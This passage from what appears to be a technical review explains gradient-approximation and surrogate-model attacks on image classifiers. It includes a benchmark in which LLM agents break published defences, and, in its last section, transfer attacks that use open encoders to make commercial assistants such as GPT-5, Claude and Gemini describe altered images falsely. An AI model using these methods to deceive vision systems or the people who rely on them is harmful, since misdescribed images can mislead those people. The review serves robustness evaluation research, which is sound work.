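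The surrogate was slightly stronger on all three sets of images, although Athalye and colleagues had found that using a substitute in both the forward and backward passes works badly. The results probably differ because of how closely the smooth version matches the target. In MixedNUTS, the undefended classifier ranks the same class highest in both versions, while removing PixelDefend's cleaning step changes the image that the classifier receives. The bypass has the practical advantage of working with existing attack software unchanged.

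Bai and colleagues also checked for one of the warning signs. When they left the reshaping function fully in the gradient, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97%, and the Square attack, which uses no gradients, misled the model on 12 images that the other attacks had missed. When they mostly bypassed the function, the Square attack found no such images.

### Cleaning images with diffusion models

DiffPure and its successors have the same aim as PixelDefend but use a diffusion model, a much better image generator. They add random noise to an image and remove it over many steps, and both the randomness and the length of the computation make an attack harder. Ordinary backpropagation would have to store intermediate results for every step, which takes a lot of memory.

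According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's developers reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. They had computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) explains that these gradients are exact in theory but depend in practice on the numerical solver. As an alternative, it describes a surrogate process with fewer denoising steps, which makes ordinary backpropagation feasible. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another diffusion-based defence, warns that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy.

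Later evaluations therefore compute the full gradient. *ADBM* (2024) does this by storing some intermediate results and recomputing the rest, and it averages over many random runs. Adding more steps or runs did not raise the success rate, which suggests the attack had reached its limit. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients with memory use that does not grow with the number of cleaning steps.

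A poor substitute can make a weak defence look strong. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports two attacks on a diffusion defence that classified 70.7% of unaltered images correctly. The first attack, which took its gradients from a separate image-to-image network, only reduced accuracy to 69% at a perturbation size of 8/255. The second, which ran for two days on two data-centre GPUs, reduced it to about 20%.

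Simple cleaning steps are still used too, and the 2018 methods still defeat them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that look at web-shop pages. JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence, but BPDA reduced it to 8.3%. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% under an attack that averaged over two noise draws per step. The test used only 60 pages and perturbations large enough to see.

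### Language models that attack defences

Breaking a published defence takes an expert's time, and many defences are never independently tested. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured whether language models could do this work. They started with 612,495 papers and ended with 51 defence implementations that they could run. They added 24 cleanly written versions of defences from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and its attack counted as successful if accuracy fell below half its original value.

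The agent had to run the defended classifier, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step and then extend this to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the real implementations in the March 2025 version of the paper, completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively.

Many attempts failed because the agent could not convert complicated code, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Others failed because of obfuscated gradients. In one case the agent wrote a substitute derivative that returned the sum of the input pixels, which let the program run but gave no useful direction. When PGD followed misleading gradients, the agent never found the right correction.

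Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only 6 of the 51 real implementations. By July 2025, a later version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 had broken 30% of the real implementations, the best result for a single model, and that several agents together had broken 37%. These models were released in 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. A success in the benchmark does not always refute the original paper, because some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

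### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. During training, the network picks a label at random, half the time according to its own probabilities and half the time with equal chances for every class, and receives a reward only if the label is right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way had 55.77% accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 7, compared with 5.00% for the same network trained normally.

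The transfer tests suggest that the reward-trained network has obfuscated gradients. Perturbations made on that network left it with 48.84% accuracy, while perturbations made on the normal network reduced it to 8.29%, so an attacker with full access did far worse than one with a surrogate. Raising the budget fourteenfold, from 0.5 to 7, lowered accuracy under PGD only from 71.17% to 55.77%, which is a fifth warning sign.

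Zou and colleagues also ran PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, which reduced accuracy to 15.76%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation within that limit has an L2 norm of at most 1.74. All the perturbations that succeeded are therefore also within the L2 budget of 7, so the true robust accuracy at that budget can't be higher than 15.76%. The reported accuracy was 55.77% because the L2 attack missed many perturbations within its budget that would have succeeded.

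Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their training makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. They still consider this gradient-level protection, since it would hinder an attacker who uses only standard PGD. It offers little protection against an attacker who can switch to a different norm or train a normal network on the same images.

Zou and colleagues get better results by adding adversarial training, and part of this gain seems real. The combined network kept 30.88% accuracy against perturbations from the normal network, compared with 9.53% for a network with adversarial training alone. Under L-infinity PGD at 8/255, the figures were 38.49% and 25.08%. However, perturbations made on the other adversarially trained network reduced the combined network's accuracy to 22.56%, while those made on the combined network itself reduced it only to 46.91%, which is a warning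 sign. They did not design an attack specifically for reward-trained networks, and they acknowledge that one might expose further weaknesses.

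## Fitting a differentiable surrogate to a classifier without usable gradients

To use BPDA, an attacker must know which step of the target blocks the gradient and have the parameters of the rest. An attacker without this information, or whose target has no useful gradient anywhere, can instead train an ordinary network to imitate the whole target. The imitation only has to be accurate near the images under attack, but there it must match both the target's labels and how the target's output changes as the image changes.

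### A slope for a yes-or-no rule

Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when a brightness value $x$ is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. At $x = 0.6$, a tiny change in either direction leaves the answer at "yes". The gradient is zero, and an attacker who wants a "no" cannot tell which way to go. A logistic curve of steepness 20 gives nearly the same answers but has a slope everywhere:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-0.5)}} .$$

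At $x = 0.6$ the curve has a value of 0.88 and a slope of 20 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 2.1. The slope is positive, so the attacker lowers $x$. Two steps of 0.06 bring it to 0.48, where the real rule outputs "no".

A closer fit would be less useful. With a steepness of 200, the curve almost matches the rule, but its slope at 0.6 is less than one millionth. In a network with many units, the gradients of other units would swamp a gradient that small.

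The attacker also has to query the rule with inputs on both sides of its threshold. If the attacker adds random noise of up to 0.05 to the value 0.6, every noisy copy gets a "yes", and a surrogate can fit those copies with a constant output, which has no slope. With noise of up to 0.2, a quarter of the copies fall below 0.5 and get a "no".

### Stochastic substitute training

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, used noisy copies in this way to attack defences that obfuscate gradients. Their attacker sees the target's logits but not its parameters, and does not know what defence it has. The attack has four steps:

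1. Copy the images to be attacked several times and add random noise, with a different maximum strength for each copy.
2. Send all the noisy images to the target and record its logits.
3. Train a surrogate to reproduce those logits.
4. Run Carlini and Wagner's attack on the surrogate, and check after every step whether the altered image misleads the target.

With $N$ noisy images and $K$ classes, the surrogate's training loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of logits:

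$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big(Z^{\mathrm{target}}_j(x_i+r_i) - Z^{\mathrm{sur}}_j(x_i+r_i)\Big)^2 ,$$

where $r_i$ is the noise added to image $x_i$. The noise seldom changes the target's label. It does change the logits a little, and from many such changes the surrogate learns which directions lower the score of the correct class. Several strengths are necessary because the attacker doesn't know how far the images will have to move. A surrogate that has seen only weak noise may suggest perturbations too small to fool a robust target, while one that has seen only strong noise may suggest larger ones than necessary.

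Logits show the effect of weak noise better than probabilities do. Suppose a two-class target gives the correct class a logit of 20 and the other class 0, and noise lowers the correct class's logit to 19. The probability of the correct class changes only in the ninth decimal place, and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds both values to 1.

The checks in the fourth step also guide the attack. The attack keeps reducing the weight on keeping the perturbation small until an altered image misleads the target, then increases it to search for a better perturbation. Later runs require a wider margin $\kappa$ on the surrogate, which makes transfer more likely. The attack therefore uses the surrogate to generate perturbations and the target to select among them, which takes several hundred queries per image in addition to those used for training.

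Hashemi and colleagues measured how much adding noise to the surrogate's training images helps an attack on an undefended MNIST classifier. They trained one surrogate on 2,100 noisy copies of each of 100 digits and another on the same number of exact copies. The perturbations that fooled the target had an average L2 norm of 1.57 with noise and 3.10 without, or typical changes of about 14 and 28 brightness steps per pixel. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on the target needed 1.25. Noise therefore halved the perturbation, leaving it about a quarter larger than the white-box one. The experiments on the two defended targets below include no noise-free comparison.

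### Random feature nullification and thermometer encoding

Random feature nullification sets random pixels to zero before classification, half of the pixels in this test. Its developers reported that it resisted 71.44% of adversarial digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.25. They had not published their code, so Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the defence and trained a surrogate on 70,000 noisy digits.

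The defended model can give the same digit different labels, so the researchers classified each altered digit 100 times and set three standards for success. The attack always succeeded when it had no fixed budget, and the table gives the average L2 norm for that case. It also gives the success rates at an L-infinity budget of 0.25. The last column is for FGSM on a surrogate trained with Jacobian-based augmentation.

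| Wrong labels required in 100 runs | L2 norm, no fixed budget | Success at 0.25 | Success at 0.25, Jacobian-based surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 2.13 | 94% | 47% |
| More than 70 | 2.43 | 92% | 33% |
| More than 90 | 2.96 | 75% | 20% |

The comparison favours the new method because the Jacobian-based surrogate learned only from labels, and its attack made one attempt per digit without checking the target. Hashemi and colleagues also did not try a direct query attack without a surrogate, which logits would have allowed.

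For thermometer encoding, Hashemi and colleagues attacked the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Athalye and colleagues had used. They trained four small surrogates, each on eight noisy copies of the 10,000 test images, with maximum noise from 16/255 for the first to 40/255 for the fourth. Attacks on a single surrogate fooled the target on 96% to 99% of 100 images, with average L2 norms of about 3.5. Attacking all four together fooled it on every image and reduced the average norm to 2.79. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that each surrogate copies the target's boundary better around some images than others.

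The failures with single surrogates occurred because the gradient of Carlini and Wagner's loss becomes zero once the chosen wrong class leads by $\kappa$ on the surrogate. If the target still gives the right label at that point, the attack makes no further progress. A larger $\kappa$ should help.

This 100% is not comparable with the BPDA result at about 8/255, because that budget limits the L2 norm to 1.74 and the average perturbation here was much larger. The experiment shows that the surrogate leads to adversarial examples at moderate distances without any knowledge of the defence, but not that the defence fails at the budget its developers intended. The two rival attacks needed much larger perturbations still. Jacobian-based augmentation reached 32% with an L2 norm of 6.83, and Liu and colleagues' method, using four ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, reached 39% with a norm of 7.47.

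### Classifiers that look up their answers

Weightless neural networks have no multiplications or gradients. The standard type, WiSARD, converts each pixel into a thermometer code and divides the bits into groups. Each class has one memory table per group, and the bits in a group form an address in its table. Training writes a 1 at every address that the class's training images produce. To classify an image, WiSARD counts how many of each class's tables return a 1 and chooses the class with the highest count.

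Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, attacked such a classifier on MNIST. Their surrogate was a plain network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They trained it on the ordinary digits to match the target's whole output distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

$$\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} ,$$

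where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities that the target and the surrogate give class $k$. The sum is zero when the two agree. If the target is 60% sure of a 4 and 40% of a 9, a surrogate that answers 90% and 10% has the right label but a loss of 0.31. It has to learn that the digit is a close call, which a label would not reveal.

The researchers then attacked the surrogate at an L-infinity budget of 0.15. They also attacked the lookup model directly with simulated annealing, a random search that moves one pixel at a time just past a threshold in the model's code. The search usually keeps moves that shrink the correct class's lead, but sometimes accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. The table shows results for codes with one, two, four and six thresholds per pixel. The first four rows give the share of perturbations misleading the surrogate that also misled the lookup model.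 The last row gives the direct attack's success rate on digits that the lookup model had classified correctly.

| Attack | 1 threshold | 2 thresholds | 4 thresholds | 6 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.87% | 7.09% | 21.15% | 23.61% |
| I-FGSM | 8.69% | 13.57% | 30.99% | 35.66% |
| MI-FGSM | 7.43% | 15.00% | 25.45% | 39.68% |
| PGD | 4.18% | 8.22% | 17.12% | 30.80% |
| Direct search, L2 budget of 3 | 60.2% | 74.9% | 89.6% | 94.8% |

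The attacks misled the surrogate on 89% to 95% of the digits, so counting all digits would lower the transfer rates only slightly.

Direct search did far better, but under a different norm. The surrogate attacks could make a larger total change, with an L2 norm of up to 4.2, but could change each pixel by at most 0.15. A code with one threshold changes only when a pixel crosses 0.5, and just 2.9% of pixels are within 0.15 of that value. The direct search could turn up to 36 black pixels mid-grey within its limit on total change. Some of the low transfer is therefore real resistance to small changes, and some may come from a poor surrogate. A direct search limited to 0.15 per pixel would separate the two, but Coutinho and colleagues did not run one.

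With six thresholds, the lowest is at 1/7 (about 0.143), so the attacker can push even a black pixel past it and can therefore change any pixel's code. The transfer rate still stayed below 40%. Changing a code only changes which address the classifier looks up, and the new address may return the same value as the old one.

The finer codes barely improved accuracy, which stayed between 94.5% and 95.0% on ordinary digits. A related model, BTHOWeN, concentrates its thresholds around each pixel's average value in the training data. For a pixel that averages 0.8, four thresholds might all lie between 0.76 and 0.84, so a small change can flip all four bits. An attacker can exploit this without a surrogate, since randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 at each pixel reduced accuracy from 95.20% to 10.12%. With evenly spaced thresholds, the same noise left accuracy at 94.33%.

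### Transfer between model types

An attacker who has a non-differentiable model's parameters can often attack it without training another model. Papernot and colleagues devised such attacks in 2016 to test how well perturbations transfer between different kinds of classifier.

- A decision tree asks a series of questions about single pixels and ends at a leaf with a label. The attack finds a nearby leaf with another label and changes only the pixels that the questions on the way there mention.
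- A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The attack replaces this choice with a weighted vote, in which a training image $z$ has weight proportional to $e^{-\|z-x\|^2}$, and runs FGSM on the result. If the nearest 4 is at a squared distance of 1 and the nearest 9 at 2, they receive 73% and 27% of the vote between them. The shares change smoothly as the image moves.
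- A linear support vector machine, or SVM, separates classes with flat boundaries. The attack moves the image straight towards the boundary of its class.

They trained one model of each kind on MNIST, plus a neural network and a logistic regression model, and tested every model's adversarial digits on all the others. Most of the attacks used $\varepsilon = 0.25$ or changes of similar total size. Of the digits made using the logistic regression model, the SVM misclassified 91.43% and the decision tree 87.42%. Depending on which model was used to make the digits, the tree's error rate ranged from 47.20% to 89.29% and the neural network's from 0.82% to 38.27%. A majority vote of the five models misclassified up to 44.14% of the digits.

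These rates do not rank the sources fairly, because the tree attack changes very few pixels. Its perturbations were about a tenth of the size of the others, so they had little chance of misleading a different model. The tree's own vulnerability may also have little to do with gradients. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in any direction will probably push some of them across a tree's thresholds, as random noise did with BTHOWeN's, but the study did not test random noise.

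The decision tree was also the hardest model to copy. Neural surrogates trained on its labels agreed with it on only 49% to 63% of test digits, compared with 77% to 89% for the other four types of model. Yet adversarial examples made with models trained without the tree's labels easily fooled it, so an attack does not always need a faithful copy. The choice of surrogate still matters, because linear SVMs trained to imitate the neural network or logistic regression agreed with them on about 12% of digits, barely better than guessing.

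### Right labels and a wrong slope

A surrogate can also match the target's label on every input and still have a gradient that points an attacker the wrong way. Suppose a surrogate for the yes-or-no rule answers "yes" for any score above 0.5, and its score falls steadily from 0.9 at $x = 0.6$ to 0.7 at $x = 0.8$. Both labels are right, but an attacker who starts at $x = 0.7$ and follows the gradient to lower the score will raise $x$, moving away from the real threshold.

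*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) reports the same problem in SVMs that score an image by its similarity to stored training examples. Similarity is $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the example. A large $\gamma$ makes similarity fade quickly with distance, so the SVM's score is nearly flat between examples. On a toy problem with two features, SVMs with $\gamma = 100$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$ both classified every test point correctly. Gradient steps from the same two starting points reached the first SVM's boundary, but on the second SVM they moved away from the boundary or took far longer to reach it.

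The effect was just as strong on MNIST. Two SVMs that distinguished ones from twos, with $\gamma$ at 0.05 and 0.125, were both 99.5% accurate. Gradient steps turned ones into twos 100% of the time on the first and 36.3% on the second.

With all ten digits and $\gamma = 0.5$, the attack succeeded about 24% of the time. It lowered the score of the current class, which can also lower the runner-up's score. If the two scores go from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.3, the label stays the same. Han and Rubinstein therefore had the attack reduce the ratio of the two scores, which in this example would have risen from 1.5 to 1.67. Success increased to 100% with changes of about the same size, so the SVM had never been robust. This fix depends on both scores being positive. On another set of digits, where the runner-up's score was negative, success rose only from 38.2% to 71.2%.

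The improved attack also transferred between SVMs trained on separate parts of MNIST, succeeding on 65% to 72% of digits. A digit counted as a success if the target mislabelled it at any of the first 15 steps. This measure is generous, since an attacker who couldn't query the target would have to choose one step in advance.

An attacker who can see the target classifier's logits can test a surrogate's gradients before relying on them by adding the same small noise to both models' inputs and comparing how their logits change. Agreement on labels is only weak evidence that the gradients are similar.

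### Spiking networks and the choice of smooth derivative

A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over several time steps and sends a pulse when the total passes a threshold. The threshold is another yes-or-no rule with no useful slope, so developers train networks of these neurons by replacing the derivative of the step with that of a smooth curve. Researchers call the replacement a surrogate gradient, although it involves no second model.

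Attackers usually reuse the derivative from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that such attacks may be ineffective and give a false sense of security. It evaluates each network by trying a range of derivatives until an attack succeeds.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, examined what makes a derivative suitable. A common choice is

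$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\big[1+(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u)^2\big]} ,$$

where $u$ is the neuron's distance from its threshold and $\alpha$ sets the sharpness. A sharper curve is closer to the real step but fades sooner. For a neuron 0.5 from its threshold, the derivative is 0.29 with $\alpha = 2$ and 0.04 with $\alpha = 20$. No single value suits a network in which some neurons are close to their thresholds and others far away.

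The attack gives each neuron its own sharpness at each time step, roughly in inverse proportion to the neuron's average distance from the threshold so far in the attack. If a neuron with an average distance of 0.5 gets $\alpha = 2$, one with an average distance of 0.05 gets $\alpha = 20$. The attack also uses a version of PGD that adapts its step size for each pixel. The table shows attack success at 8/255 on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Both columns use this version of PGD.

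| Type of neuron or input | Derivative from training | Adaptive derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky neurons, the usual type | 75.11% | 88.44% |
| Neurons without leakage | 76.54% | 90.47% |
| Parallel spiking neurons | 78.62% | 98.56% |
| Leaky neurons with randomly coded input | 60.64% | 62.84% |

The network of parallel spiking neurons appeared to resist about a fifth of the attacks that used the training derivative, but it resisted fewer than 2% of those that used the adaptive one. For the usual neurons, most of the gain did not require adaptation, since a single well-chosen sharpness for the whole network raised attack success to 84.04%. The exception was randomly coded input, where an older method did slightly better than the adaptive derivative, at 63.60%.

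Short attacks can also make a poor derivative look good. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives its curve by comparing the neuron's output at random distances above and below the current total, then averaging. Only pairs on opposite sides of the threshold contribute. In Wang, Zhao and colleagues' tests on the usual neurons, this method had a 68.76% success rate, lower than that of the ordinary training derivative. They note that earlier comparisons stopped after ten steps, which favors methods that improve quickly at first. Their own success rates were still rising slowly after 1,000 steps.

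These results cast doubt on claims that spiking networks are naturally robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that some undefended spiking networks withstood attacks about as well as several leading defences, and linked this to gradients with few non-zero entries. Such gradients may reflect real insensitivity to the input, but they may equally come from a surrogate derivative that falls towards zero too quickly. In that case, attacks using a better derivative would find adversarial examples that the original attacks missed.

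Some spiking networks learn by local rules, which adjust each layer without passing an error signal back through the whole network. Gradients computed by those rules mislead an attacker. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) instead computes gradients through a separate surrogate network, using smooth derivatives, and then applies the resulting perturbations to the locally trained target.

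The choice of derivative also affects the defence. Adversarial training of spiking networks typically generates its examples with five to ten PGD steps and the same derivative used to train the network. These networks are therefore trained against a weak attack, as the network with thermometer encoding was.

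## Commercial models that describe images

Assistants such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini answer questions about a picture in whole sentences. Their developers keep the parameters and design of the part that processes images secret, so an attacker has to make the perturbation on open models and upload the altered image. Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai's labelling service this way in 2016, using an ensemble of public classifiers. Attacks on the newer models mostly use open image encoders as surrogates. Success is harder to define than for a classifier, because a free-form description can be partly wrong.

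### Moving one picture's vector towards another's

A model that describes images usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, one for each small patch and often one for the whole picture. A projector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. If a perturbation changes the vectors enough, the language model describes something that is not in the picture.

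CLIP, the OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, has an image encoder that anyone can download. It gives two photographs of trains similar vectors, and a train and a dog less similar ones. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a second picture $x_t$ and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{j} w_j \Big[ 1 - \cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\, f_j(x_t)\big) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

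where the $f_j$ are the surrogate encoders and the $w_j$ their weights. The attacker can use MI-FGSM as before, with this sum in place of the classification loss.

Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with a dog at (1, 0) and a train at (0, 1). Their cosine is 0. If the perturbation moves the dog's vector to (0.6, 0.8), its cosine with the train is 0.8 and its cosine with the original dog is 0.6. A person still sees a dog, but the encoder places the picture closer to the train than to the original dog. An untargeted attack only moves the vector away from the original, so the attacker doesn't choose what the model will describe instead.

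### Why an open encoder can stand in for a secret one

The perturbation also has to move the vectors inside the commercial model. It could do so if the surrogate and commercial encoders learned from similar pictures and captions, because they would then tend to link the same visual patterns to the same words. The two encoders could also respond alike if they share a similar design, such as cutting the picture into patches and processing them with a transformer. Outsiders cannot check either explanation while the companies keep their encoders and training data secret.

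Tests on open models give some support to the idea that shared training matters. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, used a transformer version of CLIP to perturb pictures and change one word in their captions. When other models had to find the right caption for a picture, the attack succeeded in 83.0% of cases against a convolutional version of CLIP, compared with 61.5% against ALBEF and 65.0% against TCL, which combine pictures and text differently. The two versions of CLIP share both their training data and their training objective, so the test cannot separate their effects.

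An attack built on a single open encoder usually fails against commercial models. In Yuan, Mao and colleagues' *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a targeted attack using three CLIP encoders succeeded on 44.5% of pictures against GPT-5.4, 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash. With one CLIP encoder, the rates were 6%, 23% and 14%.

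Encoders also rely on different parts of a picture. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took the fifth of the patches that mattered most to each model, then divided the number of patches two models shared by the number that either had chosen. The result was 0.156 for a large CLIP and SigLIP, another open encoder, and 0.095 for a smaller CLIP and SigLIP. Two random selections would score about 0.11, so these encoders agreed little more than they would by chance.

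### The Bard study and M-Attack

Yinpeng Dong and colleagues applied this kind of attack to Google's chatbot in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023). Their attack pushes a picture's vector away from its original position in several surrogates at once. Zhang and colleagues re-ran it with three CLIP encoders and random resizing. This version caused GPT-4o to describe 45.7% of pictures incorrectly, compared with 36.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 53.3% for GPT-5.4.

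The Bard study's optimisation method, SSA-CWA, is much less effective with a target picture. When Yuan and colleagues used it that way on 100 pairs of pictures at 16/255, it never succeeded on any of six commercial models. Liu and colleagues had found a similar gap between untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers.

M-Attack, which Zhaoyi Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, made targeted attacks practical. At each step it crops a random part of the picture, enlarges it, and moves that crop's vector towards the target. The perturbation therefore has to suggest the target's content in many places and at several sizes. The paper's title gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Yuan and colleagues measured lower rates on newer models, from 23.4% for GPT-5.4 to 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but part of the drop may come from how they counted success.

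### Making the description wrong

The grounding-driven attack of February 2026 uses a caption to decide where to perturb. GPT-4o first describes the picture in a short sentence. A method based on CLIP then finds the patches that match the sentence, and the attack perturbs those patches most. The attack pushes the perturbed picture's vectors away from those of both the caption and the original picture, and treats the patches for each noun separately.

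With three CLIP surrogates, this attack succeeded on 80.0% of pictures for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% for GPT-5.4. Another vision-language model judged whether each description was wrong. The captioning experiments used 1,000 photographs, though the main text gives no separate count for the commercial models.

The budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture. The attack allows every pixel to change by up to 1.6 brightness steps, plus an average of 6.4 more, distributed in proportion to how well each pixel matches the caption. A pixel that matches three times as well as the average may change by up to 1.6 + 3 × 6.4 = 20.8 steps. If the rival attacks had a limit of 8 steps everywhere, as the paper's settings suggest, the comparison favours the new attack.

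Zhang and colleagues also altered 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 to choose among four diagnoses. They report a success rate of 61% but no error rate for the unaltered X-rays, so the attack may not have caused all of the errors.

Yu and colleagues, in June, tried to remove the part of the gradient that reflects the surrogate's own habits. They run a second attack on a nearly meaningless picture, the average of the whole dataset with a little noise. The resulting perturbation gives a reference gradient $g_r$, and they subtract most of the main gradient $g_m$ that points the same way:

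$$d = g_m - 0.9\,\frac{\max(g_m \cdot g_r,\, 0)}{\|g_r\|_2^2}\; g_r .$$

If $g_m$ is (3, 4) and $g_r$ is (1, 0), the corrected direction is (0.3, 4). The attack adds this direction to its ordinary gradient before each step.

The attack used ALBEF as its only surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and scored 67.7% on Claude 3.5, 67.5% on GPT-4o and 62.4% on GPT-4o-mini. An older attack, SA-AET, scored 52.7%, 58.7% and 55.4% respectively. A picture-by-picture comparison of the two attacks covers at least 480 photographs for Claude 3.5 and more than 900 for each of the other two models.

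These scores are weak evidence of misrecognition. An attack counts as successful if the CLIP similarity between the description and the picture is below the average for unaltered pictures. About half of unaltered pictures would normally fall below that average, so an attack that changed nothing could score around 50% unless the researchers had first removed those pictures. The attack's score of only 10.5% on BLIP-2, an open model, is hard to reconcile with the stated measure without such a filter. The comparison does suggest that the correction improves on SA-AET, but it doesn't show how often the models named a wrong object.

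### Making the model describe a chosen picture

The May attack by Yuan and colleagues treats both the vectors and the gradient as mixtures of slow and fast variation. The vector for the whole picture already captures what neighbouring patches have in common, so the attack also matches the fast variation between patches, which carries more of the detail that distinguishes one object from another.

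It does the opposite to the gradient, weakening the fast variation across pixels on the theory that this part is mostly specific to the surrogate. It multiplies each component by $(1-d)^{1.5}$, where $d$ runs from 0 for the slowest variation to 1 for the fastest. A component at $d = 0.5$ keeps 35% of its strength, and one at $d = 0.9$ keeps 3%.

The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of pictures at 16/255. Leaving out the gradient filter reduced success from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 72.7% on Claude Opus 4.6. On Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 50.8% to 53.1%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. M-Attack-V2, the strongest earlier method, reached 37.9%, 64.5% and 47.5% on the same three models. The researchers had switched off M-Attack-V2's search for additional target pictures, so these may not be its best results.

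In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026), Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy find a picture's vulnerable regions by asking a model questions. They cover one small square at a time with grey, then ask for a neutral description, ask whether the target is present, and suggest that it is. The squares that affect the answers most get more of the perturbation, up to 16/255. With 40 squares, this takes 121 queries, including one for a description of the uncovered picture.

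The VISTA-Proxy version sends these questions to an open model, Qwen3-VL, and sends nothing to the commercial model until the picture is ready. VISTA-Victim sends the questions to the commercial model itself, which costs 15 to 21 cents per picture. Both compute gradients on eight open encoders, five of them versions of CLIP. The table gives success rates on 100 pairs of pictures.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
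|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 97% | 85% | 70% |

FOA-Attack extends M-Attack by also matching groups of patches. On GPT-5 and Gemini, the differences between the four attacks are too small to mean much with 100 pairs. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, the questions clearly helped only on Claude, where removing them lowered the success rate from 70% to 19%.

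### A new object or a partial drift

In both targeted studies, the commercial model describes the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Yuan and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success in their main results, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy require only 0.3.

Yuan and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to give descriptions a score between 0.3 and 0.5 if they are related but not very similar, at least 0.5 if they have the same subject, and at least 0.7 if they have the same core meaning. If an attacker alters a photograph of a butterfly to resemble one of a train in a canyon, a description of a rocky valley without a train might count as a success with a threshold of 0.3, but it should fail with a threshold of 0.7. The table shows how the success of each study's strongest attack depends on the threshold.

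| Model and study | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Yuan and colleagues) | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (Yuan and colleagues) | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Yuan and colleagues) | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Yuan and colleagues) | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Yuan and colleagues) | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Yuan and colleagues) | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% |
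| GPT-5 (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | 97% | 69% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | 85% | 59% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | 70% | 31% | 11% |

The keyword results are similar. GPT-5's descriptions under VISTA-Victim contained at least one of three words for the target's content in 91% of cases, at least two in 39%, and all three in 22%. Complete replacement of the content is therefore much rarer than the headline rates suggest.

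A description can get a high score even if it still mentions the original object. The instructions to GPT-4o allow a high score when one text adds information that does not contradict the other, so "a butterfly in front of a train" could score high.

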